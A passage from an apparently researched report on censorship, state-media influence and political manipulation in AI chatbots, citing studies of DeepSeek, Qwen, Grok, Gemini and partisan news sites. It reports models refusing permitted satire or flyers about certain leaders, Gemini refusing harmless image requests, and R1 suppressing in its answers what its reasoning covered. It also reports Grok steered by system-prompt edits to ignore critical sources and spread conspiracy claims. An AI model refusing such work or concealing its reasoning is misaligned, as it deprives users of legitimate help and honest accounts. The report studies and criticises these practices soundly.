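Outright refusal was rare, with 12 topics producing an error message or an empty reply. For another 72, or 11%, the reasoning used words from the topic but the final answer contained none of them. Most of these cases involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. None of 20 harmless comparison topics, such as the Maui wildfires, had this result. But even if the true rate for harmless topics were also 11%, a sample of 20 would have about a one in ten chance of showing none.

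Qiu and colleagues then gave each piece of reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, and treated its reply as the expected answer. Compared with these replies, R1's answers to questions about specific events often lacked words such as "transparency" and "oversight". Its answers on broader subjects more often used "innovation", a common word in the Communist Party's newspaper.

These word counts are weaker evidence than the 72 missing topics, partly because V3 is a different model with its own style and restrictions. The words most often missing from R1's answers included "objective", "core" and "dimension", which sound like planning notes. V3 may have used those words only because it received R1's notes as its prompt.

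On some questions, the official position already appears in the reasoning. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, and R1 failed all ten in both Chinese and English. Its reasoning described Taiwan as an inseparable part of China "since ancient times" and included a reminder to "accurately convey" the official position, so it was partly a plan for what to write. R1's reasoning and answers agree on Taiwan, so comparing them would reveal nothing.

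### Controls in the model and in the service

Part of the control comes from software around the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how DeepSeek's official app monitors questions and answers and can interrupt or overwrite a reply. In November 2026, AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) recorded what this can look like to a user. The group asked nine models about feminism in China, and twice text appeared and then vanished. In one test, DeepSeek had found 29 search results on whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts, opened reports about accounts closed for "inciting gender antagonism", and begun to summarise them before the text disappeared.

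The same model can answer differently when another company hosts it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed clearly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but the answers from the version hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not.

Models that anyone can download also give censored answers, so the online service is not the only source of control. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied downloadable Chinese models in March 2026 and found that they often still contain facts that their answers suppress. Qwen3 frequently made false statements about the Tiananmen protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but it occasionally answered the same kinds of question correctly, so it must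 have learned the correct answers. The researchers had picked questions that Qwen3 tended to get wrong, so their results don't show how often it gives false answers in general.

The data filters in these models therefore did not remove all of the forbidden knowledge. The controls affect a model's answers more than what it has learned. This may be enough for a government that mainly wants to manage what the public reads, since most users ask once and accept the reply, but it does not ensure that the model will produce the approved conclusion in every setting. Output screening also has a theoretical limit, because it has to recognise meaning, which people can express in countless ways.

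Control was still uneven almost a year after the standard took effect. In October 2026, Ozerov reported in *How pro-China are Chinese models?* that GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and cited extensive documentation by the United Nations and others. Models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were much less open in a test by the German company Aleph Alpha, giving balanced answers on 967 sensitive topics only 17% to 41% of the time, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). The two findings are compatible because they concern different models and questions.

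### Whether a model can inherit censorship

Many companies outside China use Chinese models to train their own. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on answers generated by another, the teacher. American officials worry that this will also transfer the teacher's political restrictions to the student.

*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, July 2026) reported a test by the San Francisco company CTGT. The company trained a student model on the output of a teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then gave both models 152 pairs of questions. Each pair had one question about China and one about a similar subject elsewhere. For example, one pair covered the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, two famines under communist rule. Four AI models from other companies scored the answers. The student did not inherit the censorship. When asked about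 detention camps for Uyghurs, the teacher answered that there was no evidence of them, while the student answered that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

CTGT's founder, posting as cgorlla, gave more detail in the forum post *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. On the main political questions, the teacher model, DeepSeek, treated Chinese subjects differently from other subjects by 45 points on a 100-point scale. Every student model stayed within one point of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the model it was built on.

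The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the headline suggests, which is that one model's censorship did not spread to an unrelated model through answers about something else. The training answers dealt with finance and contained nothing sensitive about China. GPT-OSS did not have DeepSeek's restrictions to begin with, so there were none for the training to remove. CTGT expected this result because earlier research suggested that hidden traits pass mainly between models with the same starting point. A model trained on DeepSeek's answers about Chinese history might well copy them, and a model built on another Chinese model might have restrictions of its own.

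CTGT also has a commercial interest in the subject. It builds distilled models for financial firms, some of which hesitate to use anything of Chinese origin. It says its models are not based on Chinese ones. It has published its questions and code so that others can repeat the test.

### The same tools for safety and censorship

Ball and Hackemann argue that the methods of AI alignment, which aim to make a model behave as people intend, serve safety and censorship equally well. The same training that makes a model withhold instructions for a bomb can make it withhold the history of a massacre. Whoever defines the unacceptable content therefore decides what the model withholds.

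They compare three points at which a model can be controlled. Filtering the pretraining data takes a lot of computing power and requires access to the whole training process, but it changes what the model knows. Post-training takes less computing power and makes lasting changes, though others can partly reverse them. Output screening and hidden instructions take little computing power and are quick to change, but their effect is superficial because they leave the model's knowledge unchanged. The Chinese standard uses all of these approaches, from excluding sources to checking answers.

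Every such method suppresses something, so Ball and Hackemann need a way to tell misuse from legitimate protection. In their view, a use is clearly misuse if it meets either of two conditions:

- It violates internationally recognised human rights, including freedom of expression, freedom of thought and access to information.
- It serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor contest it.

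The first condition distinguishes between rules in the Chinese standard. Rules against defamation or disclosing private information protect people's rights, while a rule against harming the national image restricts access to information for the state's benefit. Yet a company may use the same classifier and annotators to enforce both kinds of rules. Rules against hate speech are harder to judge because, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge, societies disagree about where free expression ends.

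The second condition is less precise. Most commercial developers do not disclose their filters, and a company that blocks an answer to avoid a lawsuit or a scandal is also serving its own interests. Under a broad reading, much ordinary filtering would count as misuse. The condition works better for extreme cases, such as an owner who secretly changes a chatbot to promote their own political views.

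Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, because models without safeguards can help criminals and have harmed vulnerable users. They recommend giving independent auditors access to training methods, testing models for suppressed information in many countries, and preserving competition so that users can switch. They admit that disclosure rules offer little help when the state is the censor, and in that case they recommend tests that don't need the developer's cooperation, like those in the studies of DeepSeek.

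The best reply to their warning is that governments don't need alignment research to censor AI. China blocked ChatGPT in February 2023, and it had censored search engines and social media with older tools long before that. Even a simple word list can block any answer that mentions Tiananmen. On this view, alignment research adds little to a determined censor's power, and everyone else would lose its benefits if it were held back.

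This is a convincing argument against stopping the research but a weaker reason to ignore the risk, because banning foreign chatbots does not give a government a useful one of its own. The paired question banks show that China wants a model that refuses the forbidden questions and still answers harmless ones about its history and people. A word list does this badly, as the filtering of C4 showed. More accurate classifiers and better post-training would make such a model easier to build and its censorship harder for users to notice.

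## Judging text by its source: state media and partisan websites

The Chinese standard binds only companies that serve the Chinese public, but text that the Chinese state writes for its newspapers also reaches American models, because their developers collect pages from the same web. A developer could try to keep this text out by ranking sources and excluding government websites and state newspapers. The operator of a chatbot that searches the web could do the same when choosing pages for an answer. Both approaches assume that a page's address reveals who wrote its text.

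### Scripted news on unofficial websites

In *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues measured how much of this text is in a training collection. They started with two sets of Chinese articles, which they call "state-coordinated media". About 531,000 articles had appeared in party and commercial newspapers in response to scripts from the central government. Another 199,000 came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

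They compared these articles with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training collection derived from Common Crawl. They scored each pair of documents from 0 to 1 by how much their five-word sequences overlapped, and counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. Two assistants read a sample of pairs to check this threshold. For pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw signs of copying in 86% and the other in 95%.

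About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. The rate was about average for documents that mentioned football or the weather. For documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, it ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. The same method matched only 0.13% of documents to Chinese Wikipedia, although the two reference collections were similar in size.

Waight and colleagues checked the web addresses of the matching documents against a list of 3,383 Chinese news websites and the Chinese government's own domain. Only 12.2% came from any of these. The ten websites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer, and a site for reading novels. Together, these ten supplied less than 1% of all matches, so no short blocklist would have had much effect.

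A long blocklist would not have done much better. The listed news and government sites held 7.64% of all the Chinese documents. If a developer had blocked every one of them, the share of matching documents in the remaining text would have been

1.64% × (1 − 0.122) / (1 − 0.0764) ≈ 1.56%

The developer would have deleted one Chinese document in 13 and barely changed the proportion of state-coordinated text.

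The 12.2% figure is probably too low, because the list must have missed some news and government sites. Most matching documents shared only some passages with the state's text, and many were pages that combined several unrelated items. Waight and colleagues think most matches come from official phrases that have spread across the Chinese internet, and fewer from outlets that have to print the scripts. Some matching pages may quote the official wording to criticise it.

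Filtering by overlapping text instead of by web address would catch the copies on company websites, but it would also delete up to 24% of the documents on some political subjects. No filter can restore the criticism that censors removed from the web before anyone collected the pages. Quality filters are unlikely to help either, since scripted articles use ordinary newspaper prose and a filter like GPT-3's doesn't measure reliability.

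Paywalls and copyright objections make the imbalance worse. State-owned outlets often keep their articles free, while many independent newspapers charge readers, and the New York Times has sued to keep its articles out of training data. A developer who respects such objections, as the Apertus team did, may therefore end up with training data that contains a larger share of state media.

### From training text to answers

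Companies don't publish the training data of their commercial models, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in the models' output. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media, gave models the first ten words of each, and checked whether they continued with nearly the same words as the original. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. They completed phrases typical of other Chinese web pages no more often. The models had evidently learned the official wording, though the test can't show which websites they learned it from.

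To test how such text affects a model, the researchers then continued pretraining Meta's Llama 2, which had been trained on very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One version was trained on scripted news, another on other state-controlled news about the same subjects and dates, and a third on random Chinese web pages that did not match the state's text. All received the same post-training in English. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged whether each version's answers about China were more favorable to the government than those of a model without the extra Chinese text. A version rated more favorable 50% of the time would be no different from that model.

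Training on only 6,400 scripted articles made the answers in Chinese more favorable almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favorable, but less so. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. The version trained on random web pages called it autocratic, as the original model did.

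The experiment shows that scripted news has an effect beyond that of Chinese text in general, but it probably exaggerates that effect in commercial models. Llama was trained on the scripted articles last, and the last documents in training tend to have the most influence. The scripted articles also made up all of the new Chinese text in that version, while a commercial developer mixes such articles with billions of other pages.

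The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese and spread to languages that share characters with it, such as Japanese. If commercial models had been trained on the same kind of text, their answers should also be more favorable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine assistants could compare them without knowing which language each came from. The assistants judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favorable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

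With language models as judges, the figure was 69% for Claude Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. The larger model from each company showed the stronger tilt. Results were similar for questions that real users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese advice sites.

The last of the six studies extended the comparison to 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, such as Vietnam, Hungary and Turkmenistan. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the country's main language. Answers in the local language were more favorable to the government than the English ones where the press was less free, and about the same or slightly less favorable in the countries with the freest press. The pattern did not appear when the researchers used those languages to ask about the United States or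 China, so the models were not simply more polite in certain languages.

These models are now old, but Messing, one of the paper's authors, describes how the team repeated the main tests on current ones. Across 38 countries, less press freedom went with more favorable answers, with a correlation of −0.89 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Every current model still gave more favorable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed far more of the state's phrases from memory. This doesn't necessarily mean that their developers used more state media, since larger models memorize more of all their training data.

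### How far state media explain the difference

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model without the state's text, so nobody knows how that model would have answered. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their results could have an explanation other than state control of the media. People in China may sincerely write more favorably about their country than foreigners do, and companies may post-train their models less thoroughly in Chinese than in English. The researchers argue that state control best explains all six studies together. Their experiment with Llama supports this most directly, because they controlled the text they trained the model on.

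Waight and colleagues found no evidence that governments were intentionally trying to influence chatbots, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press report. But they worry that their results give governments a reason to start.

The developer's own choices seem to matter more than the web text. When the researchers compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o in the same language, DeepSeek's answer was more favorable to China on 99% of the questions, in both English and Chinese. Messing similarly found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favorable to China of nine current models in both languages. These results agree with Pan and Xu's findings on refusals.

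### American models that refuse to criticise foreign rulers

Models may also adopt a government's restrictions without adopting its opinions. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested this on ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Board reviews Meta's content moderation decisions. Meta also funds the Board, as The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* points out, and made one of the ten models.

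The Board chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In March 2026, it sent each model seven kinds of request about four targets in each place, such as the head of state or the government as a whole, making each request five times. It sent all the requests in English from Australia. Technical failures reduced the number of answers from a possible 14,000 to 13,524.

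Two of the seven requests, for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick, asked for critical material. The models refused these requests 34% of the time for the restrictive places and 14% of the time for the others. The Board also counted an answer as a refusal if it avoided the task, for example a limerick with no criticism.

Refusals varied widely around these averages. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests. The other eight models must therefore have refused about 43% and 18% on average. Claude Sonnet 4 produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. When Gemini 3 Pro refused flyers about Thailand and Cambodia, it nearly always cited laws there against insulting the monarch, or other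 criminal penalties.

Three other requests asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether there were good reasons to join a protest. The models refused these about equally often for both groups of countries. When they answered, they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries, often because of the danger to the protester. That danger makes the advice sensible for someone in Riyadh, but it doesn't explain why a model would refuse to write a limerick for someone in Australia.

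The Board could not establish why the models behave this way. It names training data, post-training and deliberate restrictions as possible causes, and warns that a model's own explanation is not reliable evidence. Some models' explanations cited a rule against criticising named leaders, but the same models then criticised Trump by name. Two models refused nothing, which suggests that learning from the web does not make such refusals unavoidable. Post-training that teaches a model to avoid legal or physical risk could produce them even if the training data contained no state media. Source ranking would not remove refusals that arose this way.

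The test covered only ten countries, which the Board picked by hand, and it used the underlying models without the chatbot apps built on them. The Board presents its results as a reason for companies to investigate, not as a judgment of any particular model.

### How a search chatbot picks its pages

Ranking sources before training takes effect only when the developer trains a new model, but a chatbot that searches the web can apply a new ranking the same day. This matters to many people. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots, and about 42% of those users searched for information with them.

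Such a chatbot typically works in four steps. The model turns the user's question into one or more search queries. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages. The software then fetches the text of some of them, and the model writes an answer from that text and adds links.

Sources can be ranked at several of these steps. The search engine ranks pages, possibly by how well their wording fits the query and how many other sites link to them. The operator can block some websites or restrict the search to approved ones. It can also give the model standing instructions about sources, as xAI did when it told Grok to ignore certain ones. The model may also give more weight to one page than to another when it writes the answer.

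Consistent wording seems to help a message reach chatbots' answers. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study of chatbots' political answers, which mostly cited news coverage. The chatbots reproduced the Republicans' economic message more coherently than the Democrats'. According to the study, models reproduce a message coherently when a party frames the issue the same way in its campaign material, official records and media coverage. Waight and colleagues similarly list consistent phrasing among the conditions that let an institution influence a model through the model's training data. Both findings suggest that a well-coordinated source can have more influence than its reliability justifies.

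### Who rates the outlets

An operator that wants to prefer reliable outlets needs someone to rate them. The best-known rating company is NewsGuard, which the media entrepreneur Steven Brill co-founded in 2018, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Its analysts give a website up to 100 points on nine criteria, such as whether it repeatedly publishes false claims, corrects its errors and discloses its owners. They rate the site as a whole, so its careful and careless reports get the same score.

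NewsGuard licenses its ratings to other companies, and advertisers have used them to avoid placing ads beside false stories. In May 2026, NewsGuard announced that its ratings now appear in ChatGPT and Gemini responses, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026).

Human analysts can't keep up with every new website, so an operator might ask a language model to rate outlets. Yang and Menczer tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*. The models' ratings agreed closely with each other, with an average correlation of 0.79, but only moderately with those of human experts, at 0.50. The larger models often declined to rate an outlet because they had too little information about it, while the smaller ones made more mistakes. All nine also rated left-leaning American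 outlets too favorably compared with right-leaning ones. Asking several models would not correct this bias, because they make many of the same errors.

### Russian networks and imitation local newspapers

Propagandists can exploit readers' trust in news sites, and chatbots' reliance on them, by setting up sites that look like newspapers. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who had fled to Moscow, created a network of fake local news sites. NewsGuard's *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* describes an early test, from 2024, in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers, sometimes citing the fake sites as authorities.

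Researchers disagree about how much a larger Russian operation has achieved. The Pravda network republishes pro-Kremlin material on about 150 websites in dozens of languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues reported in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review that only 5% of 416 chatbot answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. The two tests used different questions, and some of NewsGuard's assumed that a false claim was true or asked the chatbot to write an article promoting it. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, the chatbots referred to the network mainly on subjects that few reputable outlets had covered. A source ranking that only lowers a bad site's position has little effect on such subjects, because there are few better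 sources to put above it.

American campaigns have used similar sites. Journalists call them "pink slime", after a cheap meat filler, because they pass off partisan material as local news. Two NewsGuard analysts tested seven chatbots before the midterm elections of November 2026 and published the results in Politico magazine. The analysts asked about candidates and issues that six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites had recently covered. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the main figures. The percentages imply 24 answers per chatbot.

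| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 of 24 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 of 24 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 of 24 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 of 24 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 of 24 | 29.2% |

Of all 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of the partisan sites, and 7.7% cited only those sites in their text. Only one answer mentioned that a site was partisan.

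These figures don't measure how often a typical voter comes across such a site, because the analysts chose questions that the sites had written about. Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so the smaller differences between chatbots could be due to chance. NewsGuard sells labels that identify unreliable sites, so it has an interest in finding them. The chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones, but the analysts thought this was probably because the left-leaning sites publish far more often.

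Reporters at the American broadcaster NPR independently found a similar problem. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, describes asking ChatGPT which candidates for a House seat in Michigan cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon's source code includes a machine-readable label that identifies its articles as news, but the site had published only 16 stories, all about McCann. It belongs to a group of ten such sites, each promoting one Democrat. ChatGPT cited at least one of them in 19 answers, about half of those in the test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). NPR could not find out who runs the sites.

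The articles about McCann may well be accurate, but they mislead readers by looking like independent reporting. A chatbot that repeats them with a link makes it harder to notice that they aren't independent.

Chatbots also make mistakes about elections that have nothing to do with fake newspapers. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a test by the company Forum AI, in which 90% of answers about elections failed on at least one of accuracy, bias and choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error. The 90% figure doesn't show how often the sources were at fault. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, apparently on the same test, says that one type of failure was citing a foreign state-controlled outlet as an authority.

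### NewsGuard's dispute with the Federal Trade Commission

The American government has challenged the use of outlet ratings in advertising, but so far not in AI. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026) reports that NewsGuard's lawsuit against the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, reached a federal appeals court in October 2026.

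The FTC alleges that the largest advertising agencies agreed on a common standard for avoiding "misinformation" instead of competing with each other. It says companies such as NewsGuard used that label to deprive disfavored political views of advertising money. NewsGuard replied that it doesn't work with the agencies that settled the case in April 2026, and that it judges journalistic practice, not politics. It also accused the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, of acting for the conservative channel Newsmax, which has a much lower rating than its rival Fox News, according to MediaPost. The gap between these two conservative channels suggests that the ratings don't simply penalize conservative views, though it can't rule out a smaller bias.

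The dispute has developed as follows:

- In May 2025, the FTC demanded records of NewsGuard's ratings, methods and clients going back to 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*.
- In September 2025, the FTC (2025) allowed the agency Omnicom to buy a rival on condition that it does not withhold advertising from publishers because of their political views. Omnicom may still do so if an individual advertiser expressly asks.
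- In February 2026, NewsGuard sued. It argued that the demand and the merger condition violate the constitutional right to free speech, and in its complaint NewsGuard (2026) cites a Supreme Court opinion that the government may not decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression".
- In April 2026, the FTC (2026) announced a settlement with three more agencies, Dentsu, Publicis and WPP. It bars them from directing advertising according to judgements about truthfulness or journalistic standards unless the advertiser asks. The FTC then dropped its demand for records.
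- Later that month, a judge refused to suspend the merger condition while the case continues, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed.
- On 6 October 2026, the appeals judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the company had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

The FTC has reached a similar agreement with another agency, Havas, and says its orders against the other agencies are final. These orders bind advertising agencies, so an AI company may still use NewsGuard's ratings. But the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the broadcasting regulator, had already accused NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel" in a November 2024 letter to technology companies. So a company that ranks sources with such ratings can expect political trouble even if the ratings are fair.

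### When source ranking is worth using

Source ranking is quick because a blocklist can exclude a website's entire output without anyone checking its articles. This makes it useful against floods of fabricated pages. Suppose a network publishes 500 pages with a false claim, and ten honest outlets publish one correction each. If a search tool picked ten of these 510 pages at random, about 82% of searches would return no correction. Blocking the network's addresses leaves only the corrections. Real search engines don't pick at random, but a question that repeats the false claim may match the network's wording better than the corrections do.

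Judging text by its source depends on knowing the web addresses of state media and partisan sites. Anyone can register a new address, and the Kalamazoo Beacon needed only 16 articles to reach the top of a chatbot's answer. An operator could exclude every unrated site, but this would also remove small genuine newspapers and local blogs, which are often the only independent sources on a local election. The chatbot could then have even fewer sources to use.

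Respected outlets also make mistakes and have their own slant. Dodge and colleagues found that the New York Times and Al Jazeera portray Jews and Arabs differently, so an operator who prefers the Times also chooses its portrayals. Conservatives make a related complaint about American politics. Fox News reports that three chatbots, asked for the latest news about the Democratic candidate Graham Platner, largely left out a controversy over his old Reddit posts. A chatbot that relies on mainstream coverage will tend to omit whatever that coverage omits, even if every sentence in its answer is true.

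An operator can't treat raters' scores as neutral until the raters agree on a standard, and the dispute over NewsGuard shows that they are far from agreement. An operator could publish which ratings it uses, or let users choose between several. Users could then at least find out why a site is missing from their answers.

Copying between sites makes text harder to judge by its source in training data than at answer time. Scripted Chinese news had already spread to company websites before anyone collected it, and a finished model can't reliably trace a sentence back to the page it came from. A search chatbot still has the page and its address, and can check both before it answers. But even a reputable newspaper's page may repeat a government script, since foreign outlets sometimes quote Chinese state media directly.

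For partisan sites, disclosure may be a better remedy than exclusion. A chatbot could cite the Kalamazoo Beacon for McCann's plan and add that the site covers only McCann and doesn't name its owners. The voter would still get the information and would learn how far to trust it. This doesn't require a rating company to approve the site, but the chatbot must look at more than the page it cites.

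## Gemini, Grok and the US rule on neutral AI

Besides ranking sources to control which pages a chatbot relies on, a company can adjust the chatbot itself until it stops giving unwelcome answers. Google did this with its Gemini chatbot's pictures of people, and Elon Musk's company xAI has done it repeatedly with the political leaning of its chatbot, Grok. In July 2025, the American government made political neutrality a condition for selling language models to federal agencies, citing mistakes like Gemini's.

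### Gemini's historical pictures

In early February 2024, Google added an image generator to the Gemini app. Three weeks later, it stopped the app from drawing people. Gemini had produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and had apparently refused some requests for pictures of white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024).

Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had adjusted the feature to avoid known faults of image generators, such as violent or sexual pictures. Google also wanted requests for football players, or for someone walking a dog, to produce people of various ethnicities, because Gemini has users all over the world. Without such an adjustment, the pictures might have been as one-sided as those of chief executives in OpenAI's test.

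Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, said the adjustment did not account for requests that clearly should not show a range of people. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended, he said, and refused harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive. He said Google never meant Gemini to refuse to create pictures of any group.

A rule that varies ethnicity whenever a request doesn't mention it will produce historical errors. "A person walking a dog" and "a German soldier in 1943" both leave out ethnicity. Almost any ethnicity suits the dog walker, but the date and country largely determine the soldier's. Google needed a system that could recognize when the context implies an ethnicity, which takes historical knowledge as well as a preference for variety.

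Raghavan called the adjustment "tuning" and did not say whether Google had retrained the model or, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 3, rewritten users' requests. Google restored the ability to generate pictures of people in August 2024, at first for paying subscribers.

### Grok's instruction to ignore critical sources

Musk founded xAI in 2023 partly because he believed other companies were training their chatbots to be politically correct. Its chatbot, Grok, answers questions in its own app and, when users tag it, in public posts on Musk's social network X. Early versions of Grok disappointed him by giving answers he considered "woke".

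xAI's usual remedy has been to edit the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a documentary from an organisation that gives career advice on AI risks, calls this the "shallowest possible fix". The company also can't be sure how the model will interpret the new wording.

In February 2025, users found a line in Grok's prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The instruction ranked sources by their conclusions, regardless of their reliability. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone. Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as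 users pointed it out. He also said the episode showed the value of letting users see the prompts.

When Fortune later asked Grok the question, it answered that Musk does amplify disinformation. The deleted line had evidently not changed what the model had learned. But according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation by April, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects that xAI was also using other controls, such as further training. If so, the published prompt shows users only some of the ways xAI controls Grok's answers. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a request for more openness about such controls.

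### The "white genocide" answers

On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling X users about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers. It brought this up in replies to a picture of a dog and a question about a baseball player. When users complained, it apologised, then often returned to the subject.

xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt in the early hours of that day. The change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the company's statement in Beebom's *xAI Responds to Grok's "White Genocide" Posts, Blames Unauthorized Modification*. xAI promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, review changes more strictly and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the person responsible.

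The prompt applied to every conversation, so a political instruction could affect the answer to a question about baseball. On 15 May, Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, describing it as a number from "mainstream" sources. The Decoder suggests that Grok had been instructed to distrust mainstream accounts of South Africa and applied the instruction to other history. xAI didn't confirm this, and the evidence for the instruction's wording comes partly from Grok's own description of its prompt, which may be unreliable. By 21 May, Grok was again using mainstream academic sources on both South Africa and the Holocaust.

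### Musk's plan to correct the training data

In June 2025, Musk proposed the much deeper change of using xAI's next model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retraining on the result (Axios, *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale*, 2025). He said models trained on uncorrected data contain far too much garbage. He also asked X users for "divisive facts", by which he meant statements that are politically incorrect but true (The Decoder, *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok*).

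The diagnosis has some support. Musk wrote in July that the internet contains a vast amount of left-wing nonsense and much less of the right-wing kind, because "The right doesn't write very much!" Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces the post. Mowshowitz's *No, Grok, No* quotes a related explanation from an OpenAI employee who posts as roon: a chatbot plays a knowledgeable assistant, and most authoritative-sounding text on the web, such as Wikipedia and newspaper articles, is left-liberal.

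The proposed solution is harder to defend, because the model that Musk considered biased would have to make the corrections. Whoever wrote its instructions about what counts as an error would set the standard for everything the next model learned. Rewriting can also remove information unintentionally, as it did in the experiment by Maini and colleagues.

xAI does not appear to have carried out the plan in full. It launched Grok 4 in July 2025, less than a month after Musk's announcement, which left hardly any time to rewrite a training collection and pretrain a model on it. For a later model, xAI's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5* names publicly available material from the internet as the primary source. The company may have rewritten some of that material.

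Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia with articles generated by Grok, is the closest thing to a corrected body of knowledge that the public can read. xAI launched it in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, which Musk considers politically slanted. Many of the first articles followed Wikipedia's text closely and carried a notice acknowledging this. Even a project meant to replace a source can therefore inherit much of its content.

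### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI told Grok over the July 4 weekend to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Fortune (2025) reports that xAI also added an instruction to assume that media viewpoints are biased. Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute.

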